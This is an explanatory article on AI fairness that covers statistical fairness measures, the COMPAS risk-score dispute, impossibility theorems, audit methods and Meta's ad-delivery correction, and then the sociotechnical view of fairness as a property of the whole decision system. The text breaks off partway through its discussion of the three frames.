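# Sociotechnical and Through-Life Approaches to AI Fairness

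## Statistical fairness measures and why people dispute them

Algorithmic fairness, or AI fairness, is the study of when the use of a predictive model treats people unfairly and what to do about it. Courts, banks, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies use such models to estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested, repay a loan, do well in a job or fall ill, and then act on the estimate. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers work on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the debate concerns fairness in its ordinary sense, which is itself contested, in places where people now rely on algorithms.

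Most technical work on AI fairness is statistical. Researchers compare a model's predictions with what later happened and check whether the results are similar for protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law restricts discrimination. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) criticises relying on this approach alone but acknowledges its advantages. A formula lets developers measure the effect of a change, and a number is persuasive when someone asks for justification. However, there are several reasonable formulas, and they conflict. A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score, brought public attention to this conflict.

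### From a score to a table of errors

Take a model that gives every arrested person a score for the risk of a new arrest within two years. A court picks a cut-off and treats everyone above it as high risk, which makes a judge more inclined to detain them. Call the people above the cut-off "flagged". Two years later the court can compare the flags with the arrest records. For a group of 1,000 people, half of whom the police did arrest again, the result might look like this:

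| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 300 true positives | 200 false negatives | 500 |
| Not rearrested | 200 false positives | 300 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means that the model predicted the outcome, whether or not that outcome is welcome. The base rate, p, is the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, which is 50% here.

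The rows give the error rates. Of the 500 people with no new arrest, the model flagged 200, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%. Of the 500 with a new arrest, it missed 200, a false negative rate (FNR) of 40%; the other 60% is the true positive rate. The "flagged" column gives the positive predictive value (PPV), which is 60% because 300 of the 500 people flagged had a new arrest. Much of the argument that follows is about whether to use measures calculated from the rows or from the columns.

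### Five measures

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags the person. S is the person's score, and A is their group, either a or b. P(X | Z) is the share of people meeting condition Z who also meet condition X.

Statistical parity compares how often the model flags each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity requires that the same share of each group receive the positive prediction or decision. A related measure, the disparate impact ratio, divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group. People often compare this ratio with a benchmark of 0.80, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, connect with the "80% rule" in the legal literature. Hardt et al. consider statistical parity a poor definition of fairness. A lender could satisfy it by accepting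 qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. If base rates differ between groups, a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would fail to satisfy statistical parity.

Error-rate equality looks only at people whose outcomes were the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

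Some fairness measures require false positive rates, false negative rates or both to be the same for each group. Hardt and colleagues call the version that requires both "equalized odds". They also propose a weaker measure, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people whose actual outcome is favourable. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. A perfectly accurate model satisfies both measures.

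Predictive parity starts from the flag instead:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

The model's positive predictions come true at the same rate in each group, meaning the groups have equal positive predictive values (PPVs).

Calibration within groups asks the same of every score, not just of the flag:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

A model is calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which the frequency must also equal the score, so that seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Writers often conflate calibration with predictive parity, which requires that flagged people have the outcome equally often in every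 group. A model can have one without the other, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, because a flag groups together people with many different scores. If most flagged people in one group score just above the cut-off and most in the other score near the top of the scale, flagged people in the second group will have the outcome more often, even though each score corresponds to the same frequency in both groups.

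Individual fairness drops groups altogether. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a measure d of how different two people are for the task at hand, and require that

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here Mx is the set of chances that the model gives person x of each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. The condition requires similar people to have similar chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart under d, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most ten percentage points, using one of the options for D that the paper considers. The condition therefore depends on d, which measures how different two people are. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply d and the public to debate it, and they admit that justifying such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

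### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool converts the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10. Defendants answer the questions, or staff fill them in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, but other answers can serve as proxies for it. Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company, told reporters that leaving out items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes the score less accurate.

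In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which charged that the score was biased against black defendants. The reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, where officials used them mainly to decide on release before trial, and had matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, and any score above "low", that is 5 or more, counted as a flag. The published counts yield these figures:

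| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as high risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

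Northpointe rejected the conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that flagged defendants of both races were rearrested at about the same rate, as in the last line of the table. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, writing from outside the company, reanalysed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low-risk category were rearrested, 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. The small gaps count against the charge that the scores exaggerated black defendants' risk, since black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same category.

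Each side also ran a regression, and the two point in opposite directions. ProPublica predicted the score from race, the later outcome, prior crimes, age and sex, and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues predicted the outcome from the score, age, sex and race, and found that race added nothing significant once the score was included. ProPublica's analysis holds the outcome fixed and compares scores, while the analysis by Flores and colleagues holds the score fixed and compares outcomes.

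Some objections to ProPublica's method matter less than the critics thought. Flores and colleagues objected that it grouped medium risk with high risk. When they counted only the high category as a flag, false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. They also objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people on probation, not for people awaiting trial. This objection is serious, but it applies more to the county's use of the tool than to ProPublica's arithmetic.

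However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in the data. The newsroom had applied its two-year limit to people without a new arrest but not to those with one, so it kept over 40% too many people who had been rearrested. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding stands. But predictive values depend on the share of people rearrested, so the 63% and 59% above are probably too high.

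Both camps measured arrests rather than crime, and Flores and colleagues say that the difference in rates reflects the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that disparity affects every figure in the table.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova gave the explanation in one line of algebra:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

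The formula follows from the table of errors. In a group of N people, there are N × p × (1−FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives, because PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1−p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. The formula holds regardless of how the model works or what anyone intended.

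Now suppose that PPV and FNR are the same for two groups. The last two factors are then equal, and the false positive rates can match only if p matches too. (A model whose flags always come true escapes, since both false positive rates are then zero.)

We can compare the earlier group of 1,000 people, which has a base rate of 50%, with another group of 1,000 that has a base rate of 30%. We assume the model has a PPV of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups.

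| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (60% of these) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (60% come true) | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model flags the same share of people who are later rearrested. Yet a person with no new arrest is more than twice as likely to have been flagged in the group with the higher base rate. One could require a false positive rate of 40% in both groups while keeping the true positive rate at 60%. The model would then have to flag 280 of the 700 people with no new arrest in the group with the lower base rate, and only 180 of that group's 460 flags, or 39%, would be correct.

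The same formula fits COMPAS. Unequal base rates make the factor p/(1−p) about 1.6 times as large for black defendants as for white defendants. The rest of the gap in false positive rates arises mostly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who were rearrested but only 52% of the white ones. Some imbalance is therefore unavoidable when predictive parity holds and base rates differ, but the size of the imbalance ProPublica found also depends on where the cut-off falls along each group's scores.

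Moving the cut-offs to equalize errors can undo predictive parity. ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so predictive parity no longer roughly held.

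The harm from unequal error rates depends on what happens to the people a model flags. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a long penalty and everyone else a short one. The difference in average penalty between two groups is then the gap between the long and short penalties times the difference in how often the model flags each group. If being flagged added ten months of supervision, then under the COMPAS false positive rates, black defendants who were never rearrested would be supervised about two months longer, on average, than white defendants who were never rearrested. Where a high score leads to treatment or other support, the same difference in flag rates could benefit the group flagged more often.

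Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. They ask for three things:

- calibration within groups, in the strict version;
- the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome;
- the same average score in both groups among people who do not.

All three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect, meaning the available information determines every person's outcome with certainty, or when base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, the easiest way to meet the conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. Relaxing the conditions slightly helps little, because a score can come close to meeting all three only in a situation close to one of these two cases. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts, so returning to human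 judgement does not avoid the problem.

Philosophers disagree about which fairness measure should be dropped when measures conflict, and the mathematics does not settle the question. Some critics, including Ben Green and Lily Hu, deny that a conflict between formulas limits fairness at all.

### Two limits of the statistical approach

The people who devised these measures acknowledged that the measures take little information into account. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can have identical statistics on outcomes, predictions and groups but arise in different ways, which might change whether someone considers them fair. A test that uses only those statistics cannot distinguish between them. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and warns that a tool that passes a given test may still do disproportionate harm, depending on how and where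 people use it.

Kaas and colleagues develop such reservations into two criticisms of the field. First, they argue that most fairness work reduces fairness to a statistic about the people who receive predictions. It neglects questions such as which idea of fairness a project should aim for and what part affected groups should have in the work, and it seldom considers anyone else the system affects, such as the clinicians who have to use a diagnostic tool. Second, they argue that developers tend to check for fairness once, shortly before or just after release, when they have already made the choices that produced any unfair result and can only treat its symptoms.

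A broad survey supports the complaint about content. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) analyses 310 articles and describes a literature that mostly treats fairness as a technical problem with technical remedies. For the complaint about timing, Kaas and colleagues offer their own reading of the field without a count. They name an exception, guidance from Australia's National AI Centre that ties responsible practices to project stages.

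Each limit has led to an approach meant to remove it. A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the social arrangements around it as one system whose parts affect each other, so it examines both the model and the people, rules and institutions that turn its scores into decisions. A through-life approach involves doing fairness work, and keeping it up to date, at every stage of the AI lifecycle, from planning and problem definition through data, training and use to retirement.

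## The case for measuring fairness statistically

Unless someone measures outcomes statistically, a court or a bank may treat groups very differently for years without anyone being able to prove it. Defenders of statistical fairness measures can make this argument without claiming that a formula captures everything fairness requires. Outsiders can also use these measures without seeing how a system works, as ProPublica's reporters did with COMPAS, using its scores and arrest records. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists this ability to test a system from outside among the measures' attractions, although it rejects nearly all of them as requirements of fairness.

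### What measurement contributes

Critics often complain that technical work on fairness takes existing institutions as given and makes marginal adjustments to their decisions. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this complaint and reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself. They argue that computing can still support wider reform, first of all by diagnosing problems. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM responded by reporting better accuracy. More research and advocacy followed, and several American cities banned their police from using facial recognition. The findings therefore helped both people who wanted the systems improved and people who wanted police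 to stop using them.

Building a model also forces people to be explicit. An employer can say that it hires the "most qualified" applicant without explaining what that means, but a model needs a defined outcome, a list of inputs and a cut-off, and others can object to these once they are written down. Abebe and colleagues give the example of pretrial risk tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Many people miss court because they had no transport or got the time wrong, whereas a bail hearing is supposed to be about defendants who will flee or hurt someone. Treating the two as one "risk" exaggerates the danger defendants pose, and others can see this choice in the tool's specification. Small differences in a goal can also matter a great deal. In earlier work on subsidies for families facing a sudden loss of income, Abebe's team compared two aims, keeping the expected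 number of families in hardship low and protecting the worst-off family. In some cases the two aims ranked families in exactly the opposite order.

Formal work, such as the impossibility results, can also show that a policy aims for something unachievable. But Abebe and colleagues warn that an institution may respond to evidence of bias by improving a tool it should have dropped, and that a measure may stop being informative once people start to aim at it.

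The second hazard has already affected the disparate impact ratio, the measure most closely tied to discrimination law. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, attributes part of the appeal of fairness measures to these legal ties, because companies want to avoid liability and lawyers have a settled body of law to apply to new tools. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission offered a benchmark ratio of 0.80 as a guideline for spotting suspect hiring procedures. According to Abebe and colleagues, practitioners now enforce it strictly while sometimes neglecting other forms of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, add that the benchmark is a crude test, not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and will often flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve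 scrutiny.

### A simulation of bail decisions

The boldest claim for the statistical approach is that it can make decisions both better and more equal. American judges decide millions of times a year whether an arrested person will wait for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used a large set of New York City cases to test whether an algorithm could predict this better than judges do.

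A direct comparison is impossible, because the records show what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done. If judges jail some people for good reasons that aren't recorded, such as their behavior in court, an algorithm that releases those who look similar on paper to released defendants will seem safer than it is.

The researchers got around this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. They took the people whom lenient judges released, whose later conduct is on record, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until the share jailed matched a strict judge's. The results can be compared with the strict judge's own record without guessing at missing outcomes, because everyone the algorithm would release did go free.

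In one policy simulation, the algorithm could either cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return. Judges might care more about violence or racial inequality than about the outcome the algorithm predicts, so the researchers checked those too. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

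These are estimates of what would happen if courts followed the algorithm's ranking, and real judges can overrule it. But they are evidence that accuracy need not come at the expense of equality. They also show how much the human decisions could have been improved, which nobody could have known without measuring them.

### When the measures conflict

A defender of statistical measures still has to say what to do when the measures cannot all hold at once. Hedden argues that most of them are not requirements of fairness. To show this, he looks for an algorithm that is obviously fair and checks which measures it violates.

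Imagine that everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and each carries a label stating its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. The algorithm reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nothing could predict better. In the case Hedden works through, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

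| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Statistical parity, error-rate equality and predictive parity all fail, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is satisfied, because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. He also argues for requiring calibration, because otherwise the same score could mean different probabilities for different groups, and anyone reading the scores would have to take group membership into account to know what to believe.

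Hedden's example works because the risks are spread differently in the two rooms. Most of room A's coins are far from the cut-off of 0.5, so they are easy to predict, while room B's are all close to it. Error rates depend on this spread as well as on how the algorithm treats people, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality. If ten people whose coins never land heads joined room B, the algorithm would correctly predict tails for all of them. Room B would then have 4 false positives among 20 people whose coins land tails, instead of 4 among 10, so its false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%. The predictions for everyone already in the room would stay the same. Similarly, if police began arresting many low-risk people from one group, that group's false positive rate would fall even though the policing had got worse.

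In a talk abstract, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel, a critic of the standard measures, proposes that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. He warns that forcing error rates to match can harm the groups it is meant to protect. He does not think calibration is enough, either. For example, a lender might score people only by neighbourhood and ignore their income. If two groups repay at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the lender still turns away reliable borrowers because of where they live.

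Hedden concedes that the rooms in his coin argument differ from races. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands. He replies that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary for fairness. That is logically correct, but it does not show that the measure is never necessary. A reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the measures are not necessary for every system but argues that they may still be necessary for some of the systems most used today. Hedden also allows that a violation can be prima facie evidence of unfairness. He separates predictions from decisions, so a court could use a perfectly fair score unfairly.

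Even calibration has been challenged. Lily Hu's argument, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score that is calibrated for black and white defendants may still mean different things for young and old defendants within each race. Only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for every way of dividing people into groups.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends error rates on different grounds. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas questions of fairness are usually about how to act. She recommends looking at the balance between false positives and false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants, but half the false negative rate for white defendants.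 A court that acts on such scores may be more willing to detain harmless people in one group than in the other.

Hellman treats a difference in this balance as an important reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself. The distinction matters because the ratio also differs in Hedden's harmless example, where it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Other philosophers have tried to identify what might be unfair when such differences appear. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King think the difference may show that a decision-maker cares less about one group. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group when its makers could have improved it without unreasonably burdening everyone else.

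Hedden and Hellman disagree less than they first appear to. Both regard unequal errors as possible evidence of unfairness, but not as proof. They also agree that ignoring group membership may not be fair. Hedden imagines unlabelled coins about which people know only that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A calibrated score then has to take into account which room a coin is in. If forced to choose, Hedden would keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore group membership. Hellman argues that designers avoid using race partly because they mistakenly assume discrimination law always forbids it, and that this mistake stops them from making algorithms as accurate and fair as they could be.

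A different response is to weaken a measure until the conflict goes away. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. This is a mathematical advance, though a defender would still have to argue that Spanning protects what people wanted from calibration.

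### Better tests

Some complaints about fairness measures are really about how people use them. An auditor typically calculates one number and compares it with a fixed threshold. Ferrara's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), uses hypothesis tests instead.

A fixed threshold for the disparate impact ratio can mislead because it ignores group size. The problem is worst for small groups, such as older women of one ethnic minority. Suppose a firm selects half of all applicants but only 7 of the 20 in a small group. The ratio is 0.70, which fails the 0.80 benchmark, but a process that gave everyone an even chance would produce a result this low about 13% of the time. If the firm instead selects 42% of a group of 10,000, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although an eight-point gap in a group that large is almost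 certainly not due to chance.

For large groups, Ferrara's test uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error, and for small groups it uses Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values for the gap. It also identifies the smallest disparity that an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. Ferrara calls the range below that limit a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to reject the assumption that the system is fair. Knowing this limit helps auditors distinguish a test that found no bias from one that could not have detected it.

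His second test, CONDOR, is for rankings whose scoring formula is secret. A gap between men and women might reflect a difference in some qualification that the job requires. CONDOR removes what the observed qualifications can explain from both the ranking and the protected characteristic, then tests whether the two remainders are still associated. If they are, people with the same qualifications are getting different ranks depending on their group.

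A third method compares explanations instead of outcomes. One feature might raise women's scores and another lower them, so that the effects cancel and men and women are selected at the same rate. Shapley values, a common way of explaining a prediction, divide it into the contribution of each feature. Ferrara and his co-authors train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from these contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if it selects them at the same rate.

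These methods address several criticisms well. The first reduces false alarms from noise, and the third examines how a model reaches its results, which no comparison of outcomes can do. Hardt and colleagues proved that different situations can produce identical statistics. These methods partly overcome that limit because they use more information than predictions, outcomes and group membership.

These methods do not resolve other criticisms. Someone still has to decide which qualifications are legitimate before running CONDOR. The Inspector can also flag a legitimate feature. If a model rewards experience and men have more of it, the explanations will reveal who is a man. Whether that is unfair depends on the job and on why the men have more experience. If arrest records overstate crime in one neighbourhood, a more careful test on those records will not correct them. Another limit, which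 Ferrara recognises, is that most measures treat people as isolated cases. A route planner, for instance, can be efficient for every driver while steering customers away from the shops in one part of a city.

### A correction in use: Meta's advertisements

The fairness measure in Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice had an unusually direct effect on a large commercial system. Researchers and journalists had shown that Meta's software could deliver ads unevenly by race and sex even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience. Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System to do so.

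For each group, the system compares the group's share of all ad views on Meta in the past 30 days, among users eligible to see the ad, with its share of the ad's own views. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for half of eligible views, but men make up 40% of the ad's actual views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, which is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible split. When the variance is too high, Meta adjusts the bids it makes on the advertiser's behalf. For ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81% by race. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

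In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so they used ads for things like golf, hair products and university courses. They did this 36 times, half for race and half for sex.

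The correction works by the settlement's own measure. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the correction and below 10% for every ad with it, including 15 ads below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction because 15 of 18 ads were already below 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the corrected ads. This makes the system look slightly better than it is, but it does not explain a change this large.

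However, the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02% more to reach each thousand people. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups in the comparison saw the ad less than before. Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-off group loses, while nobody gains.

The settlement allows this because it counts views rather than viewers, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Using a sample of political ads from 2024 as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could leave out the largest 19% of ads and still meet its target for race, which would exempt 79% of all views. They do not show that Meta has done this.

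Levelling down was avoidable. The researchers tried splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for black men, black women, white men and white women. For the same money, this simple method usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. The evaluation is therefore evidence against this choice of measure and this way of meeting it, and it gives some support to the defenders' belief that measurement can reveal a better option.

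### Diagnostics, not constraints

Narayanan counts Meta's system among the few cases in which a company could treat a problem as a discriminatory algorithm and fix or at least reduce it. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, he, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt argue that equal error rates are worth checking, but that every fairness measure is at best a diagnostic. An unequal result may alert people to discrimination somewhere in the wider decision system, but they argue that developers should never treat a fairness measure as a constraint to satisfy.

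This position fits the evidence from the coins, where a gap appears without any unfairness, and from the hair-product ads, where closing a gap helped nobody. It also lets a defender keep conflicting measures, since two diagnostic tests can disagree and both still be useful.

It is harder to apply when someone has to enforce the result. Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, for which it had not agreed to a threshold. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under those labels as well. Black users made up 43–44% of its audience when they declared it a housing ad, 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no correction. The effect was strong only for housing ads, where the government could enforce a numerical threshold.

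## The sociotechnical view of fairness as a property of the whole decision system

Explaining why Meta's correction strongly affected only housing ads requires looking at the settlement as well as the software. Supporters of a sociotechnical view think most fairness questions also require looking beyond the software. They regard fairness as a property of the whole decision system, meaning the model together with the people, procedures, institutions and appeals that turn its output into a decision.

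### From coal mines to courts

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute in London was studying how British industry could raise productivity without large investments. Trist, one of its founding members, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that output in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Small teams had once managed the whole cycle of work themselves, but mechanised "longwall" mining had replaced them with large groups in which each man had a single task and supervisors coordinated the work.

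Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, worked in largely self-governing groups and swapped roles and shifts. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high, while the usual problems continued elsewhere in the pit. The comparison is imperfect because better roof control had also allowed a different mining method in the new seam, but the men had kept their machines and changed how they worked together. Trist concluded that technology does not determine a single form of organisation, and that performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the people and the equipment fit together.

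His colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the term for organisations that depend directly on equipment for what they produce. He excluded those that mainly maintain or change social norms, which would probably rule out courts. The broader use of the term comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, cite Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle, which shows that gender norms had a surprisingly large influence on its design. Bicycles gave women more freedom to travel, and some designers tried to limit that freedom.

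### The argument, and an example

Applied to fairness, the idea leads to a short argument:

1. Fairness concerns what happens to people, including how and why others decide their cases.
2. What happens to people depends on officials, rules and institutions as well as on the model.
3. Officials, rules and institutions can change while the model's outputs stay the same.
4. Therefore, the model's outputs alone cannot establish that people receive fair treatment.

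The best-known version of this view comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They point out that a pretrial risk tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, while the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. They judge fairness by the court's decision because defendants have to live with it.

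Suppose a tool flags 30% of the people in each of two groups, so it satisfies statistical parity. Officials override a quarter of the flags in group A but otherwise follow the tool, detaining everyone it flags and releasing everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Flags overridden | 75 | 0 |
| Detained | 225 (22.5%) | 300 (30%) |

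Group A's detention rate is 0.75 times group B's. The tool's own ratio is still exactly 1, and nothing in its outputs would reveal the difference. (Whether the result fails the 0.80 benchmark depends on what one counts. The release rates are 70% for group B and 77.5% for group A, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.)

This can happen even if the officials favour neither group. Suppose they detain only people with very high scores, and that 100 of the flagged people in group A and 200 in group B have such scores. They then detain 10% of group A and 20% of group B, although they apply the same rule to everyone. Selbst and colleagues warn about this kind of case for tools that come with a promise of limited racial disparity at given cut-offs. Judges do not follow the scores consistently, and a judge who in effect uses a different cut-off may invalidate the promise.

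Officials can also remove a disparity. If the tool flagged 40% of group A and 30% of group B, overriding a quarter of group A's flags would bring detention to 30% in both. The tool's outputs alone therefore do not establish whether the groups are detained at equal rates.

Unequal detention rates also do not prove that the officials acted unfairly. Suppose that 180 of the 300 flags in each group in the table are correct and 120 are mistaken. If all 75 overrides in group A correct mistaken flags, the court needlessly detains 45 people in group A and 120 in group B. If all 75 reverse correct flags, it needlessly detains 120 people in each group and releases 75 people in group A who will be rearrested. Each group's detention rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to find out why officials overrode the flags and whether they had equally good information about both groups.

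Other critics extend the second premise to what happens before anyone runs the model. Weinberg (2022) surveys 58 critiques of technical fairness work in *Rethinking Fairness*. In one, Mitchell and colleagues note that testing a model on the people it scores can miss unfairness in how those people came to be scored. They also note that a court choosing only between release, bail and detention has already ruled out options such as more pretrial services. In another, Ochigame and colleagues describe fairness as a property of decisions, not of algorithms. Weinberg included only works that present themselves as critiques, so the survey shows the range of objections but not how many researchers share them.

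### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues trace the problem to abstraction, one of the first things computer science students learn. A programmer can treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. This makes large systems manageable, but it removes the social context that determines whether a result is fair. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three "frames", or places to draw the edge of the box.

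In the algorithmic frame, developers take the data and the target outcome as given and ask how well the model predicts the outcome from the data. A bail tool does well if it accurately predicts missed hearings for defendants who were not in its training data. Fairness cannot be defined in this frame, because developers do not ask what the data represent or which groups people belong to.

The data frame includes the system's inputs and outputs, so developers can ask, for example, whether arrest records are biased or whether errors fall more heavily on one group. Most statistical fairness work uses this frame, including the measures in the COMPAS dispute. But the frame usually leaves out the purpose of the system. Weinberg describes an example from Overdorf and colleagues in which Uber makes sure that drivers in every protected group are equally likely to find riders and earn similar wages.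 The company could do this without addressing how its algorithm holds down all drivers' pay.

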